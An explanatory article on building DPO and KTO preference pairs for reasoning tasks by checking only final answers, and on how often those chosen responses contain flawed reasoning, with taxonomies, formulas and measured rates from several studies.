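# Preference pairs chosen by final answer alone, and what they do to flawed reasoning

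## How final answers are turned into preference pairs

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. On a mathematics problem, a current model normally writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it states a result. Developers improve such models partly by training them on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

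For reasoning tasks, preference labels usually depend on the final answer alone. A response with the correct final answer becomes the chosen one and a response with a wrong one becomes the rejected one, and nobody checks the steps in between. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this contrast between correct and wrong answers as the typical way to build preference pairs for reasoning.

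### What a trace is and what the answer check reads

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) defines a trace for a question $x$ as a sequence of sentences $z^1, \dots, z^n$ whose last sentence, $z^n$, is the answer. A function $\eta(x, z)$ returns 1 if the sentence $z$ answers $x$ correctly, and the aim of training is a model whose traces satisfy $\eta(x, z^n) = 1$. The sentences $z^1$ to $z^{n-1}$ do not appear in that condition.

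A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, shows how flawed reasoning can produce a correct answer. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find the total. A sound trace halves 48 to get 24, then adds the two months to get 72. Another trace might start by putting both months at 36 clips, which contradicts the 48 given for April but also adds up to 72. A flawed positive is a response like this one, with a correct final answer but at least one invalid or unjustified step that it relies on or leaves uncorrected. Lucky guesses and remembered results can also produce flawed positives.

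### The DPO loss

Preference training began with human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

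The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The older method maximises reward while penalising the language model for moving away from a fixed starting model, and the best possible policy under that objective has a closed form. Solving it for the reward gives

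$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt only, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but probabilities the model can compute. Let $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response $y$, which is positive when training has made that response more likely. Then

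$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E} \big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \, [\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] \big) \big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the trained model close to the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data.

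At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose training multiplies the chosen response's probability by $e^5$ and divides the rejected one's by $e^5$. The number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (5 + 5) = 1$, and the loss drops to about 0.31. But the loss also drops to 0.31 if the chosen response becomes *less* likely by a factor of $e^5$, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely by a factor of $e^{15}$. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, not on their absolute levels, and this matters a good deal for reasoning.

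### KTO, a loss without pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. KTO needs only single responses marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, modelled the loss on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The basic formula is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(y)], \qquad \ell(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \big(1 - \sigma(\beta \, [\rho(y) - z_0])\big) & \text{for a good response} \\ \lambda_U \, \big(1 - \sigma(\beta \, [z_0 - \rho(y)])\big) & \text{for a bad response} \end{cases}$$

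where $\ell(y)$ is the loss on a single response and $\rho(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the trained model as a whole has drifted from the reference model (their KL divergence). The loss on a good response shrinks as its log-ratio rises above that general drift, and the loss on a bad one shrinks as its log-ratio falls below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable") set how much each kind counts. They also let a developer correct for lopsided data: with ten bad responses for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting the good ones 10 to 15 times as heavily.

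The evidence comparing KTO with DPO is mixed, although KTO seems a natural fit for answer checks because it trains on the good-or-bad marks they produce. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on a general feedback dataset and measured 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. On reasoning data, however, Lahlou and colleagues got better results from DPO, and Lee and colleagues dropped KTO after DPO consistently beat it in preliminary runs.

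### Labelling by final answer

Most requests to a language model have no single correct output. Two readers can disagree about which summary is better, and a developer who wants preference data has to pay for their opinions. But a mathematics problem usually has one answer, which the datasets store, and a computer can compare it with the model's answer. A computer can also run program code against tests and check the letter chosen for a multiple-choice science question.

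An outcome label is a mark given to a whole response based only on its final answer. The simplest way to assign one is with a rule-based verifier, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes plain comparison as simple but brittle, because a model can solve the problem and still write the answer in an unexpected form. Developers therefore combine exact matching with symbolic simplification, and instruct the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as after "Final answer" or inside a box command. Some also use a language model as a judge. In the public dataset that Lee and colleagues used, a verification program labeled most traces and a Llama model labeled the rest.

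Where no reference answer exists, a developer can use an outcome reward model, which is trained on outcome labels to predict whether a response is correct. It takes the whole response as input, but its training signal still comes from final answers. A step checker is any model or person that judges the individual steps of a response. Examples include process reward models, which score each step, and general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Developers usually build preference pairs without a step checker.

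### The standard recipe

In early 2024, preference optimisation methods that repeatedly sampled new pairs from the model and retrained on them worked well for general instruction following, but brought moderate gains or even losses on reasoning benchmarks. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure that did better on reasoning, and later work has largely kept it. On GSM8K, the procedure started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and about 7,500 training problems.

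1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
2. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the dataset's. Matching solutions go into a winning set, the others into a losing set.
3. The program walks through both sets in parallel and forms 10 pairs per problem, each with one winner and one loser. When it reaches the end of a set it starts again from the top. A round yields roughly 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
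4. The model trains on these pairs, with its own state at the start of the round as the reference model.
5. The updated model writes new solutions and the cycle repeats, four rounds in all.

The loss in step 4 is DPO plus a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The added term is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response divided by its length $|y_w|$ in tokens, and Pang and colleagues set its weight $\alpha$ to 1. This term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, so it trains the model to reproduce the chosen trace token by token, whether or not the trace is sound.

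| Training, starting from Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO without the likelihood term, one round | 61.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses only | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

The model dates from 2023 and its scores are outdated, but the comparisons still explain the recipe's design. DPO with the likelihood term scored 11.3 points higher than plain DPO trained on the same first-round pairs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, plain DPO barely changed the model's score (12.4% against 12.5%), while three rounds of the full recipe raised it to 20.8%. Pang and colleagues tracked the probabilities during training on GSM8K and found that the chosen responses became *less* likely under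 plain DPO, which is the loophole in the arithmetic above, and more likely with the likelihood term. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern late in DPO training, when the reward of chosen responses stops growing while that of rejected ones falls steeply.

The losing responses also help. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses alone reached only 65.2%, and it raised the probability of the losing responses almost as much as that of the winning ones. Sampling new pairs for a second round helped too, reaching 78.0%, compared with 74.8% from doubling the number of pairs within a single round.

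All these accuracies count matching final answers, the same criterion used to label the preference pairs. The table is therefore good evidence that the recipe makes models produce more correct answers, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning traces became sounder.

### Problems that yield no pair

A pair requires one right and one wrong response to the same problem, so a problem yields no pairs if all 30 samples are right or all 30 are wrong. If the model gets a problem right with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that $N$ samples include both kinds of response is $1 - p^N - (1 - p)^N$. For a hard problem with $p = 0.02$, this chance is about 4% with two samples and about 45% with 30. For an easy problem with $p = 0.95$, it is roughly 10% with two samples and 79% with 30.

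So the training set favours problems of middling difficulty, and drawing more samples per problem brings in more of the easier and harder ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model yielded 5,246 pairs with two samples per problem, 9,692 with four, 13,224 with eight and 16,241 with sixteen. The number of pairs can also fall as the model improves. On the multiple-choice science benchmark ARC, the recipe of Pang and colleagues produced about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the improving model gave too few wrong answers. They had raised the sampling temperature in later rounds, on both GSM8K and ARC, partly in the hope of getting more mistakes.

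When none of the model's responses to a problem is right, a reference solution can serve as the winning response. GSM8K comes with human-written solutions, and Pang and colleagues added them to the winning set so that it was never empty. ARC has no written solutions, so questions that the model never answered correctly produced no pairs.

Very few ARC questions would have had no correct samples, because a model can guess the right answer. Most have four options, so a model that guessed blindly would get about 7 or 8 of 30 samples right, and its chance of getting none right is about 1 in 5,600. Nearly every question beyond the model's ability can therefore supply "winning" traces. The pairing rule can also multiply these traces, because each question gets 20 pairs and the set of correct responses starts over when it runs out. A single lucky response could be the chosen one in all 20. Pang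 and colleagues raised the problem of lucky guesses and called the method apparently robust to it, since accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%. That gain supports the robustness of the answers, but it is weak evidence about the reasoning because the test also accepts guesses.

### The recipe in later pipelines

Reinforcement learning on the same kind of answer check has become a common way to train reasoning models, often after a DPO stage. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The team gathered around 10 million solutions to 1.6 million problems. Where a dataset lacked worked solutions, the much larger model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about eight per question. A verification tool checked the mathematical answers, and GPT-4o-mini rechecked those the tool had marked wrong. For each question at high-school level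 or above, the team used correct answers as the preferred responses and incorrect answers as the dispreferred ones, then ran one pass of DPO. That stage raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 43.3% to 50.0% and on MATH-500 from 89.3% to 93.6%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to two of them, and the MATH-500 gain is stronger evidence.

The second check covered only responses the tool had rejected, to find correct answers it had failed to recognise. It could therefore add responses to the preferred side but not remove any. Responses that reached the correct answer through bad steps had passed the first check, so they stayed on the preferred side.

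Other pipelines change where the two responses come from. *InfiAlign* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took the chosen responses from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions the source datasets had already verified, and used the trained model's own failures as the rejected ones. A language model judged the mathematics and science responses, and a sandbox ran the code. This avoids the empty winning set, but the trained model might never have written the chosen responses itself. Lahlou and colleagues took their chosen steps from human-written solutions and made the rejected ones by replacing digits at random or by asking a weaker model for the next step, so their experiments involved no answer check on the model's own output.

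The method is also used outside mathematics. *DT-Guard* (2026) uses it to train a safety guardrail, a model that decides whether content is acceptable. The training outputs contain written reasoning and a verdict, although the finished guardrail is meant to work without writing any reasoning. Outputs that agree with the reference label become chosen and the others rejected. The paper describes the objective as favouring correct reasoning paths, but the data only support saying that it favours correct verdicts, since the reasoning was not checked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a teaching text, presents the loop of generating, checking correctness, pairing and training as the way to get better reasoning data in each round. It includes the library setting that turns on both loss terms with equal weight.

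### Why developers like it, and what the label omits

This method is appealing mostly because it avoids the cost of having people read the responses, and no team could read 10 million of them. The criterion is also objective in a way that human preference is not, because two runs of the same verifier agree and a wrong solution gets no credit for being fluent. The model generates its own training examples, so the only scarce input is problems with known answers. The GSM8K results show that the method works if the goal is correct answers.

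The label ignores everything before the final answer. Pang and colleagues explicitly assumed that they could measure the correctness of the final answer but not of the steps leading to it. A trace of several hundred tokens therefore receives a single bit, and a flawed positive, which reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, receives the same bit as a sound derivation.

How often that matters depends on the problem, and Rao and colleagues worked out why. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a sampled response is a genuine solution, and $\epsilon$ the probability that the verifier accepts a response that is not. By Bayes' rule, the fraction of accepted responses that are not genuine is

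$$\frac{(1 - \alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, that fraction is about 5% on a problem the model solves half the time and about 49% on one it solves one time in twenty. The verifier is the same in both cases, but genuine solutions are rarer on the harder problem, so accidental ones make up more of what passes. A larger sampling budget brings in more of these hard problems.

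Rao and colleagues then had human experts re-examine accepted responses, grouped by how many attempts a problem needed to produce both an accepted and a failed response. The experts judged 28% of the responses incorrect at two attempts, 35% at three or four, and 49% at five to eight. These figures may include plain verifier errors as well as bad reasoning, so they don't measure flawed positives alone, but the increase with more attempts fits the formula. Automated judges rejected far fewer responses. In the five-to-eight group, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected 12.6%, compared with the experts' 49%.

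## Correct answers with flawed reasoning: kinds and frequency

Measuring flawed reasoning separately from verifier errors requires a rule for what counts as a flaw, and the result depends heavily on that rule. In one set of 154 correct physics answers by 2026 models, the share with flawed reasoning was 1%, 10% or 16% under three defensible rules.

### What counts as a flawed positive

A response with a correct final answer is a flawed positive if it relies on a bad step or leaves one uncorrected. For example, a model asked to simplify 16/64 might cancel the two sixes and write 1/4. The value is right, but the method is invalid, as 13/34 shows: cancelling the threes also gives 1/4, but 13/34 is about 0.38. The answer depends on the invalid step, so the response is a flawed positive under any sensible rule.

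Errors that a response later corrects are harder to classify. Reasoning models often try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Such a response is not a flawed positive, because the model has corrected the mistake and the final argument doesn't use it. The grading prompt in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), written for an automatic grader of Olympiad proofs, likewise gives full marks to a complete and correct solution even when discarded attempts precede it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, told their automatic judge to treat self-corrected errors as part of the model's thinking. But Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, label the first false statement in a solution whether or not the model repairs it. For example, they count an error in a solution about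 a quantum channel where the model states that a certain matrix has rank one, computes several steps later that the rank is $d$, and goes on to derive the right bound.

A slip that cannot affect the answer still counts under the definition if nothing in the response corrects it. Suppose a problem asks for $|x|$, and a model finds $x = -5$ where the true value is 5. The final answer is still correct, but the response presents a false statement as true. However, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let their annotators disregard minor errors that leave the answer unchanged, to focus on substantive flaws. That is reasonable for grading a solution, but less suitable for judging training data, because the sign error is part of the text that the model learns to produce.

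Every written argument also skips some steps, such as a proof that half of 48 is 24. Skipping a true step is harmless when the intended reader can fill it in, but it is a flaw when the skipped part is the argument itself. In an extreme example from Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B was given an AIME problem about the ratio of two enormous sums over pairs of subsets. It wrote seven steps, each with a heading, that described what one would do (derive a formula, simplify it, calculate the ratio), calculated nothing, and gave the correct answer, 245. Almost none of the sentences in that response are false. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted derivation as an error merely because the justification is incomplete, so a response like this could pass their check. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do count missing justifications that affect a solution's validity.

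A false aside counts as a flaw for the same reason the sign error does, though a redundant step that is true does no harm. Yeadon and colleagues describe a solution that gets the amplitude of a transmitted wave right but adds an incorrect description of its phase, which the question did not require.

| Response with a correct answer | Flawed positive? | Mang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues |
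|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | Yes | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Makes an error and corrects it | No | Not counted | No explicit rule | Counted |
| Makes a slip that cannot affect the answer | Yes | Counted | Annotators may ignore it | Counted |
| Leaves out the central derivation | Yes | Counted | Counted | Not counted unless a statement is false |

The last hard case is a trace that looks sound but did not produce the answer. A model might recall a result and then write a valid derivation of it. Yeadon and colleagues note that written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind an answer. Researchers call this mismatch a lack of faithfulness, and it matters to anyone who reads traces to find out what a model is doing. Such a trace is not a flawed positive, because the definition concerns only the text. If every step follows, the trace is a good example to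 learn from, however the model reached the answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a related idea, solution hacking, which means reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that bypasses the skill the problem was meant to test. Some hacks are flawed positives, such as guessing a general formula from three cases, but others are valid solutions. One of their problems asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a search instead of the intended number theory. The solution is still valid, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation and a matching product therefore proves the answer. Counts of solution hacks and counts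 of flawed positives therefore overlap but measure different things.

### Why annotators disagree

Even with a written rule, experts often disagree. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first wrong one. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning.

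In mathematics, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level training and added up to two more until three of them agreed. They still had to discard about 30% of the solutions. Most of the disagreement came from harder problems and erroneous solutions. The first three experts agreed on 96% of the error-free solutions kept for GSM8K, but on only 48% of the erroneous ones kept for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Several annotators reported that they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions.

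Part of this disagreement comes from missed errors, which more careful reading would catch. The rest comes from differing standards. For example, a teacher and a research mathematician might disagree about whether a solver may divide by $x$ without stating that $x \neq 0$, and both could defend their answers.

In the physics data, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning depends on which errors are counted. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by the role of the error. Eight errors were in an exploratory branch or were gone before the conclusion, seven were in claims the answer did not need, and seven were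 numerical or algebraic slips to which the answer was insensitive. The definition of a flawed positive roughly excludes the first eight, which leaves 16 of 154, or 10%.

Only two solutions, about 1%, lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to determine whether the last quantity in a list, a resonance frequency, goes up or down when a player puts a mute on a violin. It answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The resonance frequency also falls, so the answer was correct.

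### Six kinds of flawed positive

Mang and colleagues studied how a model reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, then collected four responses to each of 170 competition and school problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a list of failure types, and four human annotators then checked the responses, assigned the types and revised the list.

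| Kind | What happens | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model applies an operation without checking that it is allowed | Divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, and the solution turns out to be $x = 2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model tests a few cases and declares a general rule | Checks $n = 1, 2, 3$ and concludes that $n^2 + n$ is always even | 21 |
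| Miracle steps | After confused or invalid steps, the correct expression appears without a derivation | Suddenly writes $x = 1003$ | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes something convenient that happens to be true | Assumes the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error does not reach the final answer | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

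Numerical coincidences and miracle steps account for 43 of the 131 cases, about a third. The other two-thirds contain a recognisable argument with a gap or a slip, so "lucky guess" is a poor description of most flawed positives. These proportions come from one small model and may not hold for others.

One response can contain several kinds of flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues show a solution to a problem that asks for all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ satisfying a given equation. The model tried two simple pairs, which failed. It then proposed the correct pair, $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$, without showing where it came from (a miracle step). It checked this pair only at $n = 1$ and declared it a solution (inductive overgeneralisation). While arguing that no other solution exists, it computed $f(f(n))$ as $n^2$ instead of $n$, but this error did not affect the answer (outcome irrelevance).

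Numerical coincidences can be very hard to spot. In another example, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The task is to find the starting point from the point's position after six rounds. The model mistook each of the three moves for a full round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. One round takes $(x, y)$ to $(-x, 2 - y)$, and two rounds return every point to where it began. Undoing two rounds therefore gives the same point as undoing six, but the model's reasoning did not use this fact. A checker that compares only final answers cannot detect the mistake, and a hurried human reader could miss it too.

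The format of a question can also let flawed reasoning reach the correct final answer by coincidence. Competition problems often ask for the sum $m + n$ of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Mang and colleagues mention a case where the wrong probability, 9/20, and the correct one, 7/22, both give 29.

### Whether the model remembers the answer

Miracle steps seem to come from memory, with the model writing down an answer it has seen before even though its reasoning has gone wrong. Mang and colleagues tested this idea with a direct-answer probe. They made the model give its final answer without any reasoning and used beam search (a procedure that keeps the most probable continuations) to list its 64 leading candidates. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems that had produced miracle steps and 63% of those that had produced other kinds of flawed positive. Across all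 the problems in each of the four test sets, the rate ranged from 33% to 73%.

These rates are far above chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different blind guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The probe therefore shows that the model has a good deal of information about the answer before it writes any reasoning, and apparently more where miracle steps occur. The model can draw on this information when its derivation fails.

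It does not show that the information was memorised. Mang and colleagues thought other explanations were insufficient. Easy problems were unlikely to be the main reason, since the model solved under 20% of the competition problems per attempt even with reasoning. Guessing from a small set of answers did not fit either, because the rates were comparable on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions. They concluded that memorisation was a likely contributor but acknowledged that the link is only correlational.

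One of their own examples supports a different explanation. The correct answer to an AIME problem about a game played with up to 2,024 tokens is 809, which is about two-fifths of 2,024. The model's other candidates included 1,012, 675, 506 and 404, which are roughly a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth. A model that had memorised 809 would be unlikely to list other simple fractions of 2,024. Such a list is what we would expect from a model that had learned what answers to counting problems tend to look like, and in 64 attempts it could easily reach the right fraction.

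The comparison has other limits. The annotators recorded only 21 miracle steps, so the 83% is probably based on about twenty problems at most. Mang and colleagues compare miracle steps only with other flawed positives. If the right answer appeared among the 64 candidates just as often for problems that the model solved soundly, the probe would provide little evidence about flawed reasoning in particular. A better test would use problems written after the model's training cutoff, or familiar problems with the numbers changed.

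### How far guessing goes

A simple calculation shows what guessing alone can explain. Let $s$ be the probability that a model reasons soundly to the correct answer, and suppose that otherwise it guesses evenly among $m$ options. The flawed share is then

$$\frac{(1 - s)/m}{s + (1 - s)/m}.$$

This is the formula of Rao and colleagues with a verifier that accepts one bad response in $m$. With $s = 0.4$ and four options, guesses contribute $0.6/4 = 0.15$ to an accuracy of 0.55, so 27% of the correct responses are flawed. With 1,000 possible answers, as in AIME, guesses contribute 0.0006 and the flawed share is 0.15%. By this estimate, multiple-choice questions are a poor source of chosen responses, while almost none of the correct responses to open-ended questions are flawed.

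The second conclusion fails when sound solutions are very rare. With $m$ possible answers, guesses make up half of the correct responses when $s = 1/(m + 1)$, which is 20% for four options and about 0.1% for 1,000. When $s$ is lower than this, most correct answers are lucky guesses, however large $m$ is.

In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) found many correct answers with flawed reasoning while comparing reinforcement learning methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Deng selected AIME problems on which one model found the answer at least once in 4,096 attempts and another never did. Two language models judged 239 correct responses to these problems, with some manual review where they disagreed. In 231 of them (97%), an error undermined the argument for the answer. The selection makes this figure unusually high, so it doesn't indicate how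 often typical AIME solutions are flawed. It does show that a large range of possible answers does little to prevent flawed reasoning from reaching the correct one on problems far beyond a model's ability.

Some of these successes occur about as often as random guessing would produce them. On one AIME 2025 problem, the trained model was right 6 times in 4,096, where guessing would be right about four times. In the response that Deng prints, the model uses a false rule for cubes, adds a list of numbers as if they were evenly spaced, and finally multiplies 27 by 545 to get 14,735 instead of 14,715. The problem asks for the last three digits of a count, and this final error happens to give the correct answer, 735.

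Luck of that sort cannot explain every correct answer with flawed reasoning. On an AIME 2026 problem, the same model was right 74 times in 4,096, about eighteen times the rate of blind guessing, and the judge found invalid reasoning in 69 of the 74. A second model, trained without Deng's technique, was right 157 times, and its reasoning was flawed in 151 of those. Both were built on a model trained before the problem appeared, so they are very unlikely to have remembered the answer. More likely, parts of their reasoning were right and narrowed down the possible answers.

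The same is true of open-answer problems of ordinary difficulty. On Omni-MATH, Zheng and colleagues found that 51.8% of correct-answer solutions were flawed. If a model solved 20% of such problems soundly, its unsound attempts would have to reach the right answer 27% of the time to produce that share, which is about the rate of random guessing among four options. So flawed reasoning on open problems must carry information about the answer. The taxonomy indicates that this can happen when an unproved assumption is true, an unchecked condition holds, a pattern does continue, or an error cancels out.

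### Measured flawed shares

The most careful large measurement is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built to test step checkers. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and experts looked for the earliest wrong step in each.

| Problem set | Level | Correct-answer solutions | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
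| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for every model that Zheng and colleagues tested, and no model was much worse than the rest. Experts disagreed more about erroneous solutions than about sound ones. If this also held among solutions with correct answers, discarding solutions made the measured shares somewhat too low. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models do on the same problems, though the trend with difficulty has held up better.

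Wang and colleagues found the same trend by hand-checking solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH. On AIME, general-purpose Llama models had clearly higher flawed shares than models specialised in mathematics. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model did better than Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped more of the reasoning and made more logical errors.

To test stronger models, Mang and colleagues chose 32 difficult questions that their own 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each stronger model answered every question once, and human annotators checked the correct responses.

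- GPT-5: 4 of 29 flawed (14%)
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8 of 27 (30%)
- Claude 4 Sonnet: 11 of 26 (42%)
- o4-mini: 12 of 25 (48%)

These questions invite flawed reasoning, so the percentages do not describe the models' everyday work. They are also rough, since each is based on fewer than 30 responses. The annotators found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they were hard to assess, which may have raised its count. Still, the errors were ordinary. In a problem about two rectangles, every model missed a possible arrangement of four points on a line. In a problem about the last digits of row sums, two models noticed a value repeat and declared the sequence periodic without proof.

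More recent figures vary widely because they count different things. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 10% to 16% of correct answers by three 2026 models contained a false step, but very few depended on one. Ren and colleagues found hacked solutions in 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, depending on the model, with Kimi K3 at 11.0% and GPT-5.5 at 21.0%. Hacking was more frequent on harder problems, rising from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

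The figures for hacking come from an automatic detector and are not necessarily lower bounds, although Ren and colleagues describe them that way because the detector found only 61% of the cases that human experts had confirmed. The detector also flagged solutions that the experts considered clean. On the 300 solutions the experts labelled, it flagged 32.4% as hacked, against the experts' 35.2%. Given the 61% detection rate, about a third of its flags must have been false alarms. These nearly cancelled out the missed cases on that sample, but they may not do so elsewhere. For this reason, and because of cases like the six primes, the rates only loosely indicate how many solutions are invalid.

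*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, based on 10,734 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It classes a response as flawed when an automatic reasoning score falls below 0.8. By that measure, 50% to 69% of the correct answers were flawed, depending on the model. The average on GSM8K was 55%, about sixteen times the share that human experts found in ProcessBench. The two studies' models differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap on grade-school arithmetic, and most of it is probably due to the threshold. The model with the highest share may also have written the longest responses, which have more places to lose points.

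*GRACE* (2026) covers questions about a supplied text. Of the traces with at least one step that was unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This is not a flawed share, because it is a percentage of flawed traces rather than of correct answers. If, for example, 30% of all traces had an unfaithful step and 70% of all answers were correct, the flawed share would be about 21%. In some of the unfaithful traces that reached the correct answer, the model relied on remembered facts that happened to agree with the expected answer. In others it made an error and then recovered, and most of these would not count as flawed positives.

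In the human-checked results, flawed reasoning appears in a few percent of correct answers on problems that a model finds easy, and in a tenth to a half of them on problems near the limit of its ability. Differences in counting rules widen that second range as much as differences between models do.

### Why preference pairs draw more of them

Flawed reasoning is more common among the chosen responses in preference data than among all correct responses. The problems with the fewest flawed solutions are those the model always solves, and these drop out because there is no wrong answer to reject. Each remaining problem gets the same number of pairs, so a hard problem with one correct response in 30 supplies as many chosen responses as an easier one with 25.

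A made-up example shows the size of the effect. A model writes eight responses to each problem in a set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. It reasons soundly 98% of the time on easy problems, 50% on medium ones and 5% on hard ones, and one in ten of its unsound attempts still reaches the right answer.

| Problem | Correct responses | Flawed share | Chance of yielding a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
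| Easy | 98.2% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Medium | 55.0% | 9.1% | 99% |
| Hard | 14.5% | 65.5% | 71% |

Of all correct responses, 9% have flawed reasoning. Dropping the problems that yield no pair raises the share to 18%, mainly because it removes most of the easy problems. Taking the same number of pairs from each remaining problem raises it to 30%. With 30 responses per problem, the final figure is almost the same, 31%, because the extra responses recover some easy problems as well as some hard ones.

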